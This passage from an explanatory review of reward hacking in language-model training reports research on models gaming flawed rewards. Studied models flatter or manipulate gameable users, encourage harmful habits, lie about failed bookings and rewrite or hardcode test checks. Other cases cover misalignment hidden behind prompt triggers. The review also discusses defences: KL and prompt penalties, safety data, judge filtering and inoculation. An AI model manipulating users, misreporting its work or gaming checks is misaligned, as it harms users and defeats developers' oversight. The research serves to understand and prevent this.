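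The effect depends on the model trying the trick on prompts where it fails. If the policy would never use the trick on the added prompts, even a million of them provide no failed attempts to penalise. One limit of the result is that, at the two largest step sizes with the standard optimiser, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem spread. Another is that a shared error in this experiment is one identical two-digit string, whereas language models repeat a style or strategy in many different words.

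Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both shared and unshared wrong answers. Each repair removed the same number of errors, but true accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the unshared ones. With larger steps, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's scores stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

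### A penalty computed on the prompt

Some defences need no new prompts at all. The usual one is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the version that developers apply to each token of the answer:

penalty at token t ≈ β × [log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, the y terms are the answer's tokens, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The penalty applies to bad changes, such as learning to overwrite tests, and also to good ones. If the starting model gave the right next token in a proof a probability of 1% and the policy now gives it 80%, the penalty for that token is β × log 80, or about 4.4β.

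In Li and colleagues' experiment, when each problem had its own wrong answer that the verifier accepted, a strong KL penalty lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the ratio of right to wrong answers among accepted answers close to its starting value, which prevented training from eliminating the wrong ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, moves the penalty from the answer to the prompt. A language model predicts every token in a text from the tokens before it, including those in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the predictions for the prompt, but they can still change, because the same parameters produce them and the answer. The new method, prompt KL regularisation, penalises that change. In outline, training maximises

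average reward − λ × average over prompt positions of KL between π(next token | prompt so far) and π₀(next token | prompt so far)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sorts a list. At each word of the request, the method compares the policy's prediction of the next word with the starting model's. Once the answer begins, the policy can write whatever earns reward, so the new proof step in the earlier example would cost nothing.

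This can affect gaming even though the policy never has to write the prompt, because the activations the model computes for the prompt also feed into its answer. If training changes those activations so that a request for a sorting function leads to an attempt to fool the tests, the model's predictions for the prompt will probably change too. Penalising that change should keep the model's representation of the task close to the original, while still letting it learn better ways to do the task.

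On three tasks of different sizes, ordinary training produced gaming rates of up to 100%, while the new penalty kept them under 3%. Accuracy against the true answers was as good or better with the penalty. The reward and the task environment, including any loopholes, stayed the same.

Two further experiments support the explanation. The first altered a model's activations, on either the prompt or the answer, to steer it away from gaming. Steering on the prompt gave better combinations of low gaming and high accuracy than steering on the answer. The second swapped prompt activations between models, which could transfer gaming from one model to another or reduce it.

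However, the formula doesn't prevent gaming. A policy could still learn to pad its answers without changing its predictions for the prompt, especially if the trick is phrasing that works on almost any request, like the patterns at ByteDance. The penalty also preserves whatever the starting model does with a prompt, including bad behavior. For instance, Wong and colleagues' medical chatbot sometimes agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses before reinforcement learning began.

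*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also changes the training instead of the prompts. It steers updates towards regions where the reward is more accurate, based on a theoretical link between a reward model's accuracy and how flat the reward is around the trained policy. Developers usually need to know in advance which tricks the policy might find if they want to add prompts on which those tricks fail, but this method, like the prompt penalty, doesn't require that.

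## Training on user ratings when a few users can be manipulated

The flattery example suggested that a policy could stop using a trick on 98% of prompts but keep using it on the 2% where it still works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this behaviour in a real language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards, and the users were simulated.

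In this experiment, the supervisor was the user, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cost a company nothing and come from the people it wants to please. But a user may give a thumbs up to an answer that harms them.

### How the training worked

Williams and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 128,000 opening messages, many with notes about the user. In each round of training, the model being trained replied to a new batch of these messages. A second language model then took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, and discarded the rest.

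They trained the policy on those labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs only answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same prompt. The updated policy then held the next batch of conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising. No opening message appeared twice in a run, so the policy could not succeed by memorising particular conversations.

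The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of setting, which they divided into 28 narrower ones.

| Setting | Opening messages | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chats about 12 problems, such as gambling | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit (for gameable users) | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Help with 4 kinds of booking | 12,800 | Hearing nothing about errors | To pretend that a failed booking had worked |
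| Advice on 8 kinds of risky choice | 25,600 | Encouragement, after a risk that had turned out well | To play down the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions from users with 4 ideologies | 12,800 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the booking setting, every booking attempt failed, and only the assistant could see the error message. One user asked for a table for an anniversary dinner, and the trained model replied that it had reserved one. In the setting about risky choices, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model suggested taking a break from it.

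Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and in early trials with a different training method.

Training on thousands of different prompts did not prevent any of this, because the simulated users in each setting made the same kind of mistake on every prompt. In the booking setting, for example, no simulated user rewarded the model for admitting an error.

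### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated the model highly when it supported the harmful habit, while the others rated it highly when it advised them against the habit.

The model had access to notes from earlier sessions on each user's age, job, history and character, but not to how the user would rate it. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent.

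When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll says the model's behaviour towards the other 98% was appropriate or close to what it had been before training. The researchers also tried larger shares of gameable users. According to their online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on how many of them there were.

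Two versions of one user illustrate the difference. He is a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both versions had the same message and the same notes, except for two lines about his character. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as believing that the chatbot is never wrong, the same model told him that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

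In another check, a small addition to the prompt reversed the advice of a model trained this way. When a user asked whether to try methamphetamine and the prompt included no notes about them, the model advised strongly against it. It recommended the drug after the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its word as absolute truth. Yet when they asked the model whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it said no.

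The training loop takes its thumbs-down examples from the worst-rated conversations, which may help explain why it was enough for 2% of users to be gameable. Suppose the researchers rank 10,000 conversations together, 200 of them with gameable users. The model at first gives everyone sound advice, which gameable users dislike, so all 200 could land among the 625 worst-rated conversations. They would then make up 2% of the conversations but 32% of the thumbs-down examples. Real ratings may be similarly concentrated if people mostly rate conversations when they feel strongly.

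The online summary offers another explanation, that the number of examples from gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If so, adding a million conversations with sensible users would lower the share of examples from gameable users but not their number, and might not change the model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether number or share matters more, because the number of gameable users presumably fell along with their share.

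### How plain the cue has to be

A note calling the user gullible is an unusually clear cue. After reviewers raised this concern, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried other cues, which they describe in the version of their paper for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable.

- **Favourite colour:** The notes suggested that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than it had with the notes about gullibility.
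- **Clear differences in the message:** There were no notes, but gameable users wrote noticeably different opening messages. The model again learned faster than in the original test.
- **Subtle differences in the message:** The model struggled to tell the users apart from their opening messages but did better after a second exchange.
- **Identical opening messages:** The model could only find out what sort of user it had by talking to them. It still learned the harmful behaviour but often misjudged the user.

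The colour result suggests that the model doesn't need to understand why a group of users can be manipulated. Any feature that predicts their ratings may be enough. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" even slowed learning by making the model more careful at first.

In the last two tests, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Suppose, as in the flattery example, that a trick gains 1 if it works and loses 0.2 if it fails. At these rates, the average gain per conversation would be about 0.36 if half the users were gameable, but there would be an average loss of about 0.02 if only 2% were. Rare gameable users may therefore pose less risk when they are hard to recognise than when they are clearly labelled, although the model could also learn to try the trick only when it is more certain that a user is gameable.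 Williams and colleagues also expect the two rates to depend on the share of gameable users, but they did not test subtle cues with a small share.

The information a model has about its supervisor therefore matters. A model trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about the person who will rate a particular answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that keeps notes on each user can learn which tricks work on which kinds of people. Withholding those notes would make targeting harder, but it would also prevent the personal advice that they make possible. Withholding them would not have helped in the booking setting, where no user could see the error.

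### What standard tests showed

The researchers gave their models three public tests. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user expresses an opinion of the work or claims to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

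| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky choices | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

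The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The booking model's scores did not change, even though it had learned to lie about reservations.

The harmful behaviour spread easily to topics the researchers had held out, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, the model trained on risky choices also lied about bookings. The test prompts contain no notes about a gullible user, which is a likelier explanation for these results than the behaviour being confined to the training topics. In the discussion below the online summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes would produce much worse scores.

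Reading conversations from the training data works better, at least when the harm is obvious. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two with gameable users on average, and would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. But outside evaluators usually can't see the prompts a company trained its model on.

Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, which the models had not done during training. The models occasionally wrote that they were exploiting the user's weaknesses, but far more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

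### Adding safety data

The researchers first tried a form of broader training as a remedy. In every round, they mixed in examples from two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. This safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

The mixture reduced harm slightly in some settings and did little in the others. In the therapy setting, the model remained harmful, but its scores on the public tests improved substantially. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the mixture had made the model safer than the original.

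One possible reason is that the safety datasets presumably contain few prompts with notes about a gullible user. The model would then rarely have tried the trick on these datasets, so training would have had few failed attempts to penalise, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. Meanwhile, the users who could be manipulated kept rewarding the trick.

### Filtering conversations with a judge

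The second remedy changed the supervision instead. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful, even if the user had rated them highly. The researchers tried four versions:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful replies.
- It received a long list of principles to check the replies against.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2.
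- It used the general instruction, but the harmful conversations became thumbs-down examples instead of being removed.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. The benefits of the stricter threshold and the thumbs-down examples were not additive when the two were combined. Carroll reports some improvement in the therapy setting but only a little in the booking setting.

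The filter fell short for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The online summary suggests that the model extrapolated from these. For example, suppose the judge permits both "I'd advise against it" and "it's your decision" as replies to a user with a harmful habit, and gameable users consistently prefer the second. Training then moves the model away from discouraging the habit, and the model may continue in that direction until it says "go ahead", even though no such reply passed the filter. If so, a developer would have to remove both the plainly harmful answers and any consistent preference for slightly worse ones, which is much harder.

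In the booking and risky-choice settings, the judge missed much of the manipulation. This was surprising in the booking setting, because the judge's input included the error messages and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter did stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and had wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. Without the filter, the trained model invented ticket details. With it, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning that the ticket search had failed. A user with a false booking will find out on arriving at the festival, but one who decides not to go may never learn that the search failed. Carroll compares this to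 whack-a-mole, because manipulation returns in a subtler form each time as long as users' ratings still reward it.

### From simulated users to ChatGPT

The simulated users made gaming easier because they were more predictable than people. The gameable ones gave high ratings consistently, and only when the assistant supported the harmful habit, whereas real ratings are noisier. Gaming was also easier because risky choices always turned out well for the users who made them, and because the booking assistant's instructions said explicitly that users would not know about an error unless it told them. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in practice.

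Williams and colleagues did not use real users because of cost and ethical problems. They argue that their result matters if even a small minority of people rate chatbots in this way. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions.

A few months later, ChatGPT became more sycophantic after an update that included training on user ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

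OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

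OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. The sycophancy was also widespread enough for the company to recognise it within days. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the episode is evidence that user ratings can reward flattery, but not that ChatGPT learned to target a minority.

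The case is still relevant to prompt coverage. The ratings came from people using ChatGPT, so the prompts behind them matched those in use about as closely as a developer could get, although people who leave ratings may not be typical users. This close match did not help, because some of the ratings favoured agreeable answers over good ones.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. A trial that measures thumbs up can't reveal that a model is gaming them, because a model that manipulates 2% of users into rating it more highly and leaves the rest alone gets a higher average rating.

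OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with lies that users later discover, such as a false claim to have made a booking. It may help less when a user remains grateful for bad advice or never learns that the booking system failed.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. To catch behaviour that targets particular users, the tests would need to include the kinds of memory and conversation history that real users have.

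## Diluting bad examples with good ones

Adding safety data did not stop the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment. That result is hard to interpret because the simulated users kept rewarding harmful answers in every round. Dilution is easier to test when a model only imitates a fixed set of examples, because researchers can then choose how many of the examples are bad and which prompts they are paired with.

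Most such tests use emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, like code with hidden security flaws, may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice.

A common remedy for bad training examples is to mix in good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the harmful behaviour or only confines it to certain prompts. In the second case, which they call conditional misalignment, the model does well on standard questions but gives harmful answers when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

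### Poisoned fish recipes

The researchers first built sets of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. The poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. After training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these sets, the researchers asked them eight open-ended questions that are standard in this research and have nothing to do with cooking. Each question also had a version that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave these shares of misaligned answers on three of the questions:

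| Subject of the question | Ordinary version (%) | Version with a fish or sea theme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0 | 4.3 (in the maritime industry) |
| Feeling bored | 0 | 8.7 (on a fishing trip) |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0 | 1.4 (a seafood dinner) |

A developer who tested this model with only the ordinary questions would have passed it. Misalignment would have been easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

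The safe recipes could teach the models that most cooking is harmless, but none of them contained fish, so the training data had no good answers in the setting where the bad ones occurred.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In the second experiment, the good and bad examples were unrelated. The bad ones answered programming requests with code containing security flaws the user had not asked for, and the good ones were helpful replies to everyday questions. The researchers then asked the models the eight standard questions, first without a system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before a conversation) and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The template contained no request for anything harmful.

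| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard (%) | GPT-4o, template (%) | GPT-4.1, standard (%) | GPT-4.1, template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Cutting the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the template by only about a tenth. Even a model trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers under the template. On a few questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, so more dilution sometimes made the behaviour worse.

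Other code templates also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a Python programmer, though by less. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When the bad examples were poor security advice instead of code, asking the model to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to bring out misaligned answers.

Good examples worked better when they came after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions under the template, or roughly ten in 2,400. That was about ten times its rate without the template. The original model gave none. The later training therefore removed nearly all of the behaviour from GPT-4o, but what remained would be easy to miss. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some misaligned answers under the template after about 43,000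 good examples.

### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy changes the prompts on the bad examples instead of adding good ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model replied in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

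When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write flawed code, but its misaligned answers to other questions almost disappeared. Some system prompts, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code, brought them back.

Dubiński and colleagues found that quite innocent prompts can also lead to misaligned answers. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 gave such answers when its system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not.

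A stranger case used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler unless a system prompt set them off:

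- The training instruction itself raised the rate to nearly 100%. In models that had trained without inoculation, the same instruction lowered it to zero, so inoculation had created this trigger.
- "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and raised the rate to 90% in others.
- Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

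With a different training instruction, only close paraphrases of it worked as triggers. Because the triggers vary with the instruction, a developer can't easily list them in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to revive a behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one its training prompts produced. Similarity of internal state predicted the triggers better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is a correlation from one family of models.

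### The model's own answers and reasoning

Developers who use inoculation in reinforcement learning train on text the model writes itself, usually including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both conditions without reinforcement learning. They used trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, along with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when given that instruction. GPT-4.1 was given a shorter instruction than the other two.

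| Model | Trained on another model's answers (%) | Trained on its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |

On-policy data helped one model a great deal, another somewhat and the third hardly at all. A finer-grained test suggests that Qwen3-32B can benefit too. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five groups by how likely the model being trained was to have written them. Qwen3-32B's rate was 2.7% after training on the most likely group and 15.8% after training on the fourth. In a separate experiment where users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 8.0% to zero when it was trained on its own code.

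Reasoning also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it trained on Qwen3-32B's answers together with the reasoning behind them. The rate fell to 6.3% when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering but the researchers deleted the reasoning, so the text of the reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that dilution, later training and inoculation may still help, provided that developers don't treat an absence of misaligned answers to standard questions as proof that the behaviour has gone. They often remove misaligned answers to ordinary prompts and reduce them when a cue is present.

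### Which good examples help

If the bad examples share a setting that the good ones lack, a model can learn to misbehave in that setting. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) argue that this explains conditional misalignment, and they tested a remedy based on this explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice and added good examples equal to 20% of the training set. For half of these, they took an opening sentence from the fine-tuning data, such as a user's complaint about security alerts on a laptop, and attached it to an unrelated question, leaving its good answer unchanged. This adds new combinations of setting and answer without adding new questions or answers.

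The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the user's security, legal or medical situation.

| Good examples added | Security (%) | Legal (%) | Medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| General questions | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half as many general questions, each repeated exactly | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half as many, repeated with an everyday opening | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
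| Half as many, repeated with an opening from the bad-advice data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The last four rows have the same number of added examples, so the differences between them come from what the examples contained. Everyday openings gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging because a developer could use them without knowing what was wrong with the data. On standard questions with no opening, the general examples alone cut misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6%, and Mai and Kaczér's method made little further difference. Its advantage was clear only on questions with a cue.

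The method also had no effect on the original fault. When users asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, the model still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of cases. The added examples taught it not to extend the bad advice to other requests.

The setting of the good examples mattered in other experiments too. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on sound advice to researchers about keeping and sharing data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of an app's users. General safety examples did not reliably correct this, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one, but examples about users' privacy did. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the training answers fixed and varied only the system prompts on a small set of good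 examples, while the other examples kept an inoculation prompt. On average across six pairings of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, using many different system prompts on the good examples reduced the unwanted behaviour more than using one standard prompt.

### When dilution strengthens the behaviour

Adding good examples that closely match the bad ones except for the cue can make matters worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 970 examples. In the bad examples, an inoculation prompt asked the assistant to game the stated grading criterion on small tasks, and it did. The good examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

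When all 970 examples were bad, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples (about 194) were bad, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt the rate was 4.5%, so a standard test would have shown nothing unusual. These are the highest rates each model reached during training, so they are somewhat overstated. Replacing the good answers with mathematics problems lowered the rate under the inoculation prompt from 15.7% to 6.0%.

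Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. When every example is bad, the type of task and the cue always appear together, so training can link the behaviour to either one. Good answers to the same tasks without the cue rule out the task, leaving the cue. In their model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the cue is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q × g))

where b and g are the numbers of bad and good examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the good tasks resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the cue.

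Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 bad examples alone give L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched good examples (q = 1) raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. In their experiment of this size, the hidden behaviour was replying in German to users called Michael, and its rate rose from 0% with the bad examples alone to 72% when they added the matched good ones. The formula is only a sketch, and it does not explain why enough bad examples sometimes work without any good ones.

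This is consistent with Mai and Kaczér's result. Their most effective good examples included the cue, which broke the link between the cue and bad answers. Clarke and colleagues' good examples left the cue out, which strengthened that link. A developer who adds variety without knowing the cue could break the link or strengthen it. Such cues can also arise by accident in ordinary datasets.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

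All of these models learned by imitating bad examples. None of them searched for answers that a faulty supervisor would overrate, even when the examples showed gaming. The experiments therefore show that a broad training set can hide a behaviour, but not how often this happens with gaming. Reinforcement learning could either remove a behaviour that is limited to some prompts or spread it to others.

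In the Anthropic work described earlier, RLHF removed misalignment from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, more than most of the imitation experiments would suggest.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, followed gaming from one stage of training to the next. In their task, an arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine the given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the check. The researchers can tell which it did by comparing the answer with the original puzzle.

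OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for the models to imitate, and it occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 examples that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were cheats. After imitating this set, the models almost never gamed the check. Reinforcement learning then rewarded passing the check, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up gaming it on more than 96% of puzzles. The same model did not learn to game the check when it went straight to reinforcement learning without imitating the examples first.

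The models differed in how readily they learned to game the check. Two of the eight learned to game it through reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B almost never gamed it even after imitating the contaminated set, and two smaller models did so less than 20% of the time. The models seem to have learned a particular trick from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking function, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned without examples changed the target number to one it could reach.

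### Did the honest examples help?

Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Gaming began later with 5%, and in two of the models it also levelled off at a lower rate. The researchers attribute this to the share of cheats, but the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 400.

Comparing the two experiments gives slightly better evidence on whether the share or the number of cheating examples matters. Llama-3.2-3B gamed about 80% of puzzles after imitating a set with 100 cheats in 2,000 examples, but fewer than 20% after imitating one with nearly 200 cheats in 15,599. The extra honest examples seem to have protected this model, but not Qwen2.5-7B. They may have helped Llama partly by giving it more practice at solving the puzzles.

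### Spread to other coding tasks

The gaming spread beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and measured what share of the solutions passing those tests were cheats. After both stages of training, the share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for its coding version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the share reached between 10% and 14% for the three models. The models now usually cheated by writing the expected outputs into the program, which none of them had needed to do for the puzzles. An AI judge identified the cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

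The HumanEval prompts reused much of the puzzle prompts' wording, including the two files and the statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. This similarity matters given Dubiński and colleagues' results with code templates. The experiment shows gaming on new problems in a familiar format, but the models might behave differently when a user simply asks for a function.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. With inoculation prompting, the model gamed nearly every puzzle when the instruction was present and almost none without it. The researchers did not test prompts that merely resembled the instruction. Lowering the reward for cheating during reinforcement learning cut the share of cheats from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems. Deleting the cheats before imitation kept gaming near zero throughout reinforcement learning,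 and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. Finding the cheats to delete requires checking each example against the true answer, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for most of what people ask a language model to do.

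## When the style of a prompt gives away the expected behaviour

Researchers deliberately planted most of the cues in the last section, such as the poison in the fish recipes and the flaws in the code. Ordinary training data also contains cues that nobody planned. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, "Is 5+8=13?", it contradicted the user despite having the sum right, replying, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

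In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute failures like this to how developers assemble training data. A large training set combines many separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. Each collection also tends to have its own style. If the coding prompts are unusually formal, formal wording predicts that the right response is code, and the model may start writing code whenever a question sounds formal.

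Every answer in the coding collection could be correct, so the model has no supervisor's error to exploit and this isn't gaming. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes that variety will prevent gaming, because a developer who broadens a training set by adding collections adds a new style with each one. The training set can cover hundreds of topics and still let the model tell from the wording alone which behaviour will score well. Conditional misalignment, described in the last section, has a similar structure, except that the behaviour itself was bad.

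The cue can be hard to identify even when the failure is obvious. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 about many small sums, and it rejected most of them, except when the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. They also asked about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The model always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings made it say no.

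### How SURF searches for failures

Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that needs only the ability to send a model prompts and read its replies. It starts with a written description of one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a long list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian". The researchers took theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The search then repeats five steps:

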